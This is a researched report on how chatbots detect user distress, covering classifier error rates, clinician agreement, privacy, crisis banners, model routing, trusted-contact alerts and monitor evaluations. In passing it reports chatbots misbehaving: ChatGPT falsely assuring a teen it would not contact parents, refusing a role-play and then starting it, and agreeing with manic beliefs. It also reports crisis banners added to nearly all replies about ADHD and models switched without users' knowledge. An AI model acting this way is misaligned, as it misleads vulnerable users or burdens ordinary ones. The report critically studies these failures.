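OpenAI's three risk taxonomies require more than a cue such as affectionate language. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with less severe signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute cases. A month of low mood with no sign of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania may therefore fall outside all three taxonomies.

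The suicide and self-harm taxonomy covers both direct statements and signs that suggest risk only in combination. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot. Each taxonomy also describes good and bad replies, so OpenAI uses it both to find sensitive conversations and to judge ChatGPT's replies.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, screens for a wider range of conversations. It uses a small model to scan active conversations on Claude.ai, and says this classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts as well as fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. The company's written protocol for suicide risk also covers users who want guidance on helping someone else in distress. Anthropic aims to detect any moment when crisis resources might be useful, and a flag brings up a banner that points to them.

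Anthropic therefore counts it as a correct detection when its classifier flags a novelist drafting a suicide scene, whereas the EmoClassifiers' instructions are to disregard a story that the user wants help writing. Anthropic has good reason to flag broadly, because some people disclose their own thoughts through a character or "a friend", and an unneeded banner is only a minor inconvenience to the novelist. But counting these flags would be a poor way to estimate how many people are in danger, and they would be a poor basis for contacting anyone's family. Anthropic publishes figures on how appropriately Claude replies, but neither account gives the classifier's precision or recall.

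### How many users are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often its three kinds of risk appear in a week of ChatGPT use. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the number of people for the third estimate.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
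|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total. The suicide figure also leaves out users whose only signs were implicit, like the man's.

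OpenAI does not appear to have updated these estimates since, and other companies have published less. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. The paper applies OpenAI's 0.15% to the other main chatbots to estimate how many US conversations involve suicidal planning. This assumes people use them all in the same way, which is doubtful for products as different as a companion chatbot and a coding assistant.

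OpenAI warns that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot. The arithmetic bears this out. With the base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f as before, a classifier flags a share q of all users:

q = rb + f(1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the true rate is 0.07%, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1% (both error rates are invented). The classifier then flags 1.06% of users, fifteen times the true rate. A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the 0.07%. One who assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.95% will get 0.13%, and one who assumes 1.05% will get 0.01%. A difference of one false alarm per thousand users therefore changes the estimate ninefold. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so its percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

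### Why false alarms outnumber real cases

The same arithmetic limits what a company can do with a flag. Among a million users at a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 show signs of psychosis or mania and 999,300 do not. The error rates below are again invented:

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged (90% recall) | 630 | 630 |
| Real cases missed | 70 | 70 |
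| Unaffected users flagged | 9,993 | 999 |
| Precision | 5.9% | 38.7% |

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a judgement this subtle. Across 800 million users, it would still raise about 1.3 million flags a week, most of them (800,000) mistaken. People can read only a small fraction of these. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

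A second, slower check on the flagged cases can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real cases in the first column and lets through 5% of the false ones. About 599 real cases and 500 false ones remain, so precision rises from 6% to 54%, while overall recall falls only to 85.5%. This works only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. If both models mistake song lyrics for a confession, for example, the second will not catch the first one's error.

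### Errors in a deployed system

Real error rates are scarce, and the most detailed come from a mental health chatbot called Ash. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 of its sessions in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and the sessions came from users who had agreed to share data for research. Ash's safety classifier uses the two stages just described, with a fast model tuned for high recall to pick out messages and a slower language model to verify them.

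To find cases the classifier missed, the team ran a separate language model, the judge, four times over every session. Psychologists then read sessions that only the judge had flagged and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. The judge and the classifier had both flagged another 456, which nobody reviewed. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the cases found this way. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions.

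The team also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the judge's flags. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, plus five others, for a precision of 55%. Six cases are too few to establish perfect recall, and the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 54%. Precision also depends on how common such risk is, and here it appeared in one session in a hundred. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for explicit suicidal planning, precision would be about 15%.

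Staffing influenced the threshold too. In the first batch of 10,000 sessions, psychologists reviewed any session that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could sustainably read, so for the second batch the team required flags in three of the four runs. The change was probably safe, because the reviewers had read the 318 first-batch sessions flagged only once or twice and found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources. A company that used the stricter threshold from the start would not have reviewed those sessions, so it could not check whether it was missing users at risk.

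### What clinicians agree on

All these figures treat some human judgement as the correct answer, but clinicians' judgements differ. OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply from the model was desirable. This figure does not directly measure how often clinicians agree that a user is psychotic, suicidal or dependent.

It does limit how precisely anyone can grade replies. As a simple model, suppose every clinician has the same probability a of giving the correct verdict and they err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

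agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each clinician is right 82% to 87% of the time. A flawless grader would appear wrong in 13% to 18% of cases when compared with a single clinician, and a program that matched that clinician perfectly would reproduce the clinician's mistakes. A majority vote among several clinicians reduces random errors, but it cannot settle cases where clinicians hold different views of what good care is, and those cases may have no single correct verdict.

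In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues had four experts sort 206 user messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". The experts had backgrounds in psychology, mental health practice and lived experience. Any two of them chose the same category for 58% to 72% of messages, and agreement across all four gave a kappa of 0.55. They disagreed mostly about whether a message showed a crisis at all. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The experts had similar difficulty with risk-taking behaviour, but they seldom confused the remaining categories, which included suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

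The psychologists who reviewed Ash's sessions had a narrower task and did much better, agreeing in 97% of cases on whether a session contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, if so, whether the chatbot had given crisis resources. Agreement was easier because most of those sessions contained neither, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still roughly 0.9. Labels for suicide risk therefore seem more reliable than labels for milder or vaguer states. Emotional reliance, which depends on the user's life offline, is probably one of the vaguer states.

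A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the four experts more closely (an average kappa of 0.645) than they agreed with one another (0.553). It may have learned something like an average clinical opinion, which would be closer to each expert's view than the experts' views are to one another. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then used it to label about 2,000 more messages from public mental health datasets. It labelled 18.6% of them as suicidal thoughts, about 370 times the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI sees signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because of this difference, a classifier with good precision on these datasets could still overwhelm its users with false alarms on ordinary traffic.

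### Risk that shows only over time

Judging a message on its own can lead to both false alarms and missed crises. Someone may write "I want to die" after an embarrassing meeting. A question about how long life insurers take to pay a claim is routine, unless the same person said the night before that his sister would be fine once the money came. A classifier can use earlier messages in the same conversation, but if he opens a new chat, it can't use them unless the company has stored information from them.

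One of Ash's users had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages because they never explicitly mentioned self-harm. The conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a way to carry such context from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier events that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much history it should cover and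 how long it should remain relevant. In the man's case, a note might record that he hinted at suicide in connection with an insurance payment, so the next day's question would no longer look routine.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score deserves more attention, because ChatGPT may rely on a false note in several later conversations. OpenAI gives only the average, which would be about the same if two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, meaning the errors were small, or if one in six scored 1 and the rest 5, meaning many users had seriously wrong notes.

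The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or emotional reliance, although both often develop over weeks. Phang and colleagues tried a purely statistical approach to reliance. For heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a given cue and fitted a straight line through the days. Most users' lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. A rising line could reasonably prompt a closer look, but it cannot show whether the chatbot or something in the user's life, such as a bereavement, caused the change.

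Waiting for a pattern can also make a system slow. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts triggered no alerts to the linked parents. OpenAI disputes the test. The company said that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which cites Reuters. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts. The test can't distinguish a failure to detect risk from a failure to send alerts. But if only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts, that would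 be consistent with a system that needs accumulated evidence even when one message is explicit.

Repeated screening also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users each week, independently of earlier weeks, about 5% of them would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. At 1% a week, 41% would be. But the classifier would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime writers and nurses, so fewer users would be affected, but each of them more often.

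### Languages and cultures

The published accounts of these three systems do not break down their errors by language. The EmoClassifiers analysis excluded non-English conversations, and its detailed results cover only heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. OpenAI consults clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, which should help with its definitions, but it publishes only one worldwide estimate for each kind of risk.

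A classifier's failures in another language can be hard to notice. Suppose it catches 90% of suicidal users who write in English and 45% of those who write in a language with different euphemisms for death. If the two groups are equally at risk and false alarms are negligible, the second will appear to have half the rate of suicidal users, and the company may put less effort into helping them. The usage data would not reveal the mistake. To find it, people who know the language would have to read a random sample of conversations, as the clinicians did for Ash. Datasets in other languages are a start. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), for example, tests how well models assess suicide risk in Chinese messages from public Telegram groups, but people may write differently to a group than they do alone with a chatbot.

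Translation would not solve the problem for delusions, because psychiatrists judge a belief partly against what is normal in the person's community. Someone who writes that a dead grandmother visited in the night may be describing an ordinary part of mourning in their family or religion. A classifier trained on labels from people who don't share that background may flag the message as psychosis. Slang causes problems even within English. In one of the three sessions where Ash gave no crisis resources, the user had written "SH", an abbreviation for self-harm that was ambiguous in context.

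### The privacy of an inferred state

Automated detection can create a record that a user may be suicidal even if the user has never told anyone. Phang and colleagues tried to limit the intrusion by having classifiers process ChatGPT conversations without human readers and storing only the resulting categories. But they linked those categories to internal user identifiers so they could follow people over time and compare the categories with survey answers. Dated labels for a person's loneliness and dependence are sensitive even without the conversations.

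Developers who never read live conversations cannot say how often their classifier misjudges them. Stamatis and colleagues could measure errors because users had agreed to share their data and psychologists read the transcripts. The team withheld the transcripts to protect those users, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects users planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. At the precision calculated above, most people whose conversations such a system sent to reviewers would not have been planning to harm anyone.

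Safety summaries make inferences about users riskier because they put them in writing and store them. The case for the summaries is still strong, since a chatbot without some memory cannot connect a remark made one day with a question asked the next. OpenAI reduces the risk by limiting the summaries' scope and lifetime and by keeping them separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies. But OpenAI does not say in its announcement how long a "limited time" is, or whether users can see and correct a summary. The summaries' average factuality score is 4.34, so some will need correcting. Keeping them separate from personalisation also matters commercially, because a record of who is lonely, and at what hour, would be just as useful for deciding when to prompt someone to return to the app.

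## What a chatbot does after it detects distress

A chatbot that detects distress can respond in ways that range from softening a sentence to messaging a parent to check on their child. The milder responses change only the reply, and the user can ignore them. Stronger ones switch the user to a different model or involve other people.

### Detection inside and outside the model

Some responses come from the chatbot's language model, which its developer has trained and instructed to notice distress. Others come from a separate classifier that scans the conversation and triggers a product feature. Claude uses both. In the system prompt *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, Anthropic tells Claude to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of completing the task. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes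 the helpline banner on Claude.ai to "a separate detection system".

The model can fit its reply to the conversation, for example by finishing the man's email and then asking what he meant about the insurance. A classifier can't write such a question, and the banner it triggers is much the same for everyone.

But the model's behaviour is harder to keep consistent. Anthropic found that the models it released in June 2026 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt. Behaviour can also get worse over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but break its rules many messages later. A persistent user is less likely to influence a classifier, because it takes no part in the conversation. A classifier can also block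 a reply, switch models or alert a reviewer, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining the chatbot.

The model may lack information about what the rest of the product does. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which gives the full account of the parental alerts test described earlier, includes a chat in which ChatGPT told a fictional 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact the user's parents, even though parental alerts were on. In another test, ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13, but the account kept its adult settings. The false assurance about parents is the more serious error, because a teenager might disclose something because of it.

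### A different tone

The mildest response is a warmer tone, with no other change that the user can see. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to use supportive, empathic language with people who write about hurting themselves.

Sympathy can make things worse if the chatbot keeps restating how bad everything is. In its prompt, Anthropic warns against repeating a person's feelings back to them (reflective listening) when this would amplify negative emotions. A chatbot can also misjudge what someone wants from it. Common Sense Media found that Claude reliably offered crisis resources in emergencies but often chose badly between giving information, listening and referring the user elsewhere.

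Experts and companies disagree about whether the chatbot should ask questions. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to Common Sense Media's crisis prompts contained a question, often a check on the user's physical safety. Afterwards, 13% did. Common Sense Media considers this a loss because clinicians use such questions to judge how urgent a case is. Anthropic, by contrast, instructs Claude to avoid safety-assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, and to state its concern and offer resources instead. One reason may be that Claude, unlike a hotline worker, cannot send help if the answer is worrying. The drawback is that Claude doesn't find out what the user meant by an ambiguous remark.

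### Grounding and gentle disagreement

When a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, both companies want the model to accept the feeling without confirming the belief. In OpenAI's sample reply to the man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, ChatGPT goes on to explain that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile. It suggests grounding, a way of calming panic by focusing on one's surroundings, and asks him to name things he can see, touch and hear. It then asks whether he would talk to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

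A chatbot can fail by being too agreeable. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. A chatbot that treats this as playful, or asks curious questions about it, reinforces the belief. Chatbots also have difficulty continuing to act on signs of distress. One of Common Sense Media's testers described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

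A chatbot can also disagree too much. Anthropic trained one of its 2025 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to push back more, and found that this could seem excessive to users. Its current prompt adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not a sign of losing touch with reality.

OpenAI's sample reply ends by inviting the frightened man to keep talking. That may be right for someone alone at night, but Common Sense Media criticises ChatGPT for similar invitations to teenagers in crisis, because they keep the user in the chat when a doctor or another adult would help more. It is impossible to tell from the reply alone whether such an invitation serves the user's wellbeing or the company's engagement figures.

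### Refusing part of a request

A model can also withhold the dangerous part of an answer and help with the rest, usually because of the request combined with its context. OpenAI calls its method safe completion, and trains ChatGPT to use it when earlier messages make an ordinary-looking question more worrying. Under Anthropic's rules, if someone asks about suicide for research, Claude answers and adds a note offering to help find support. If someone mentions distress and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude withholds the information and addresses the distress. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude gives no precise diet or exercise targets for the rest of the conversation.

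OpenAI uses a classifier, separate from the model, to block replies that break its rules. In 2025 the company admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was.

A chatbot can also say it refuses a request and then carry it out. Common Sense Media's testers asked for a role-play in which a character threatens to harm herself, and ChatGPT declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. The opposite failure, known as a hard stop, is to refuse everything and end the exchange. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argues that cutting off a person in crisis can itself be harmful. Its survey of company policies from February 2026 lists Google's Gemini as redirecting high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

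### Crisis banners

Google has since moved towards keeping the conversation open. In April 2026 it announced a card with one-touch options to call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* that the card stays on screen after someone uses it, while the chat continues. Gemini shows a milder "Help is available" panel when mental health comes up without signs of immediate danger.

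Claude's banner offers helplines for the user's region and a link to Koko, a nonprofit whose online tool guides people through a safety plan in about five minutes. The plan lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic doesn't share any part of the conversation with the helplines or Koko, and users can dismiss the banner without consequences for their account. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours, so it doesn't constantly interrupt a novelist. But if the novelist becomes distressed themselves an hour later, any new offer of help has to come from the model.

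Saltz and Leibowicz describe Meta's safeguards as mainly tools for other developers. Meta's Llama Guard classifier has a category for suicide and self-harm, and companies that build products on Meta's models decide whether to add blocking or banners.

The most common failure is not offering a resource, such as a hotline. Psychiatrists advising Common Sense Media judged in advance that 201 of its mental health prompts called for one. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the teen launch and in 23% afterwards. The share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. Replies that urged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, so ChatGPT may have partly replaced hotline referrals with referrals to trusted adults. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings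 did not necessarily cause the drop in hotline referrals.

Chatbots also give crisis resources to people who don't need them. None of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, yet 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. Users who see a hotline number under every answer may stop noticing it before they need it. A hotline number is also a weak form of help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects the patient with the next provider, worked much better than an electronic referral.

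### Break reminders

A clock or message counter can trigger a break reminder without any estimate of the user's emotions. ChatGPT suggests a pause during very long sessions. Across nearly 2,000 prompts on teen accounts, Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The counter apparently restarts with each new chat, so a teenager who spends the whole evening on the app but keeps starting new chats would not trigger a reminder.

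A reminder that ignores the user's state can also interrupt someone when the chatbot is their only company. Other automatic features can be badly timed too. Far into a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two versions of a reply, and an hour into one about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. The feedback system evidently didn't use whatever the model had detected about the user.

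### Routing to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that sends sensitive messages to a different model, because some models handle distress better than others and a user may have chosen a weaker one for its style. OpenAI had announced the idea early that month as a safeguard for acute distress. Paying subscribers then noticed that a model they hadn't selected was answering some of their messages, and The Decoder reported that the trigger had widened to "sensitive or emotional topics".

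The subscribers objected on several grounds:

- They could not see the switch. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".
- They could not turn it off, although they were paying for a particular model and considered themselves able to judge their own risks.
- It disrupted ordinary work. A user in the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* complained that the substitute was more limited and was affecting ongoing projects.
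- It disregarded attachment. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, another thread, a long-term user described changing the model while keeping its name as a betrayal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models only temporarily and one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He compared this switching to the existing practice of sending hard questions to a model that reasons for longer.

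The comparison is only partly convincing. A user who asks a hard question wants the better answer, whereas many of these users had deliberately chosen the model that OpenAI was moving them away from. Naming the model on request helps only those who already suspect a switch. OpenAI could have addressed the complaint about secrecy by labelling each rerouted reply, although the label would also reveal that the system had judged the message emotional. The complaint about attachment is harder to resolve, because people who rely emotionally on one model have the most to gain from a more careful reply and are also likely to be hurt most by the change.

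### Human review and alerts to other people

The most intrusive responses let other people know about the user's state. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature for adults, which works as follows:

1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
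3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It contains no details or transcript.

The human check filters out many false alarms, but it requires staff. Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning had a trusted contact, and that each review took five minutes. The reviews would occupy 25 people full-time, not counting the time spent on false alarms. If a quarter of those users had a contact, OpenAI would need 625 full-time reviewers.

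So far, Trusted Contact is easy to miss. A producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and nothing during the set-up mentioned it. In voice mode, where Trusted Contact does not work, ChatGPT at first answered that the feature did not exist. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving a number. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to name a contact if they believe they are a burden.

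Parents of teenagers can receive similar alerts if the two accounts are linked. Common Sense Media received four during weeks of testing. On one account, 541 prompts warranted a crisis resource and two alerts came, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. On a second account, tested after the teen launch, 251 prompts warranted a resource and two alerts arrived within an hour. One alert can cover a whole series of messages, and repeating it each time would soon teach parents to ignore it, so these numbers don't mean that the system missed hundreds of crises. The delays are a better reason for concern, as is the lack of a time in the two later alerts, which left the parent unable to tell whether the conversation was still going on.

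Police involvement is rarer. In 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers might contact law enforcement about an imminent threat to someone else, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to police as of February 2026. When users or third parties report a concern to Anthropic, it assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, but its published protocol does not mention alerting family or friends.

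### One message under two thresholds

A threshold sets how likely suicidal intent must be before a chatbot responds to it. Suppose a man says his sister will be fine once the insurance pays out, and a classifier gives the remark a 12% chance of expressing suicidal intent. He may be planning his death, or his sister's house may have flooded and she is waiting for a cheque.

| | Banner at 5% or above | Banner at 30% or above |
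|---|---|---|
| He is considering suicide | He sees a helpline while he is still in the chat | He gets help only if the model notices the hint |
| His sister's house has flooded | He sees an irrelevant banner and dismisses it | The conversation continues undisturbed |

The right threshold depends on what the system will do. Let p be the probability that he is at risk, B the benefit of acting if he is, and C the harm of acting if he isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

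p > C / (B + C)

If a needed banner does 49 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the threshold is 2%, and he should see the banner. If a justified message to his sister does only one and a half times as much good as an unjustified one does harm, the threshold is 40%, and OpenAI should not contact her yet. These ratios are invented, but they show why one product can sensibly use different thresholds for different responses. Anthropic says it prefers offering unneeded help to missing someone who needs it, which makes sense for a banner but would be reckless as a rule for calling the police.

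### How readily to intervene

The strongest reason for caution is that people may stop talking. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. A user who learns that a remark can trigger an alert may say less next time, leaving the model and the classifier with nothing to detect. Other users feel patronised when a figure of speech prompts a hotline message, or abandoned when the chatbot they were confiding in becomes formal and repeats a phone number.

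The strongest reason for a chatbot to act is that the user may have told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. If a chatbot is the only confidant and waits for certainty before acting, the people who could help may not find out. Some people at risk also want others to know. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had had suicidal thoughts or survived attempts asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

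Users who have named a contact, know what the message will contain and get a warning before it goes out have less reason to feel spied on than users whose model changes without notice. This kind of consent helps less when a teenager's parent receives the alerts, particularly if home is part of the problem. It doesn't help people who would never name a contact. For them, the chatbot has only the milder responses, which work only while they are willing to keep talking.

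## Whether detection reduces harmful reinforcement

Detecting distress helps the user only if it improves the conversation. The clearest test would give similar users the same chatbot, with or without a detector, and compare how they fare. A few experiments have done roughly this with simulated users, language models instructed to play a person with a given condition. Most other evidence compares successive models or whole products, which differ in much more than their ability to detect distress.

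### Adding a monitor to an unchanged chatbot

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces both simulated users and a monitor. The simulated users play vulnerable people who chat with characters on popular role-play services. Each one answers clinical questionnaires for depression, delusions or psychosis before and after the conversation, and a worse score counts as deterioration. Without the monitor, simulated users deteriorated in more than 34.4% of the simulations. The monitor, placed between the user and the character, tracks the user's state, predicts harm and gives the character corrective feedback. Significantly fewer simulated users deteriorated with it in place.

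This monitor estimates the user's state and also gives the chatbot advice on how to reply. Advice such as "don't encourage her to cut off her family" might help even if its estimate of the user's mood were wrong. A stricter experiment would include a sham monitor that gives the same advice at random moments. If the real monitor did no better than the sham, the benefit would come from the advice alone.

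*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion et al., 2025) tests a monitor called SHIELD, a second language model instructed to look for over-attachment, breaches of consent or boundaries, unethical role-play, manipulation that keeps the user engaged, and encouragement of social isolation. In a test that ran 100 synthetic conversations through five language models, SHIELD reduced the share of concerning content from 10–16% to 3–8%, a relative reduction of 50–79%.

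SHIELD caught 59% of concerning cases and left 95% of appropriate ones alone. If 13% of content is concerning, as in the middle of the range above, about 64% of the cases it flags would be concerning. If only 0.15% were concerning, that share would fall below 2%, and the monitor would mostly interrupt harmless conversations. Several of the five problems are things the chatbot does, such as discouraging someone from seeing friends. A monitor can detect that without estimating how the person feels, so part of SHIELD's success may have little to do with reading emotions.

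Commercial chatbots allow a rougher version of the same comparison. Developers sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, while the consumer app adds its own instructions, classifiers and banners. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, compared the two in a mental health evaluation published in August 2026, using privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the app than through the API.

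This comparison is the most direct independent evidence of what detectors add in real products, and it suggests that they mainly place a banner beside a reply that is no safer than before. However, the app's other instructions could make replies worse while its detectors make them better, and a test of replies doesn't cover protections outside the chat, such as a message to a trusted contact. Still, the result is consistent with the two experiments, in which the monitor could influence the conversation itself.

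### Developers' scores before and after

The largest published improvements come from developers' tests comparing a newer model with an older one. Each percentage below is the share of replies that met the developer's own guidelines.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard mental health cases | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| OpenAI, self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
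| OpenAI, emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| Anthropic, self-harm over several turns | 56% | 86% | 68% |
| Anthropic, continuing a troubled conversation | 36% | 70% | 53% |

OpenAI's results date from October 2025. The company made the tests hard so that models would not all score near 100%, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It estimates that replies breaking its guidelines became 65% to 80% rarer in live use. That estimate probably leaves out conversations that OpenAI's classifiers failed to recognise as sensitive, both before and after the change.

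Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the newer version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The automated tests showed a larger reduction, but the two results are not directly comparable because the automated tests used an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The automated tests also favor the newer model because they apply the taxonomies that OpenAI uses to teach its models, whereas the clinicians gave their own independent opinions.

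None of these scores can separate better detection from better replies. Suppose a model recognises the risk in a share d of the test cases, replies well in a share g of those, and replies well in a share m of the cases it misses. Its score is

score = dg + (1 − d)m

In a hard case, a model is unlikely to reply well unless it recognises the risk, so we assume here that it never does. A score of 27% could then mean that the older model recognised 30% of the cases and handled 90% of those well, or that it recognised 90% and handled 30% of those well. A score of 92% requires both shares to be at least 92%, so the newer model must be good at both recognising the risk and responding to it. We can't tell from the scores which of the two the older model was bad at.

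One way to find out would be to tell the older model that the user may be manic. If its replies became good, the problem was that it had not recognized the user's state. If they stayed bad, a better detector would not have helped.

OpenAI's May 2026 work on context was aimed more specifically at detection, as it was meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually. The company reported gains of 50% and 16% on tests in which risk emerges within one long conversation. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting point, because a relative gain of 50% could take a model from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also trained the model to respond to the context it noticed, so the results again combine detection and response.

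Anthropic tests a newer model by having it take over a conversation that is already going badly, and tests for sycophancy in a similar way. Taking over is difficult because a language model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text, including its own earlier mistakes. The newer model scored 70%, so it can usually change course, but the older model may have detected the danger in many of these conversations and continued anyway.

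### Newer models in independent tests

Outside tests also show that models have improved. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the others are more exploratory.

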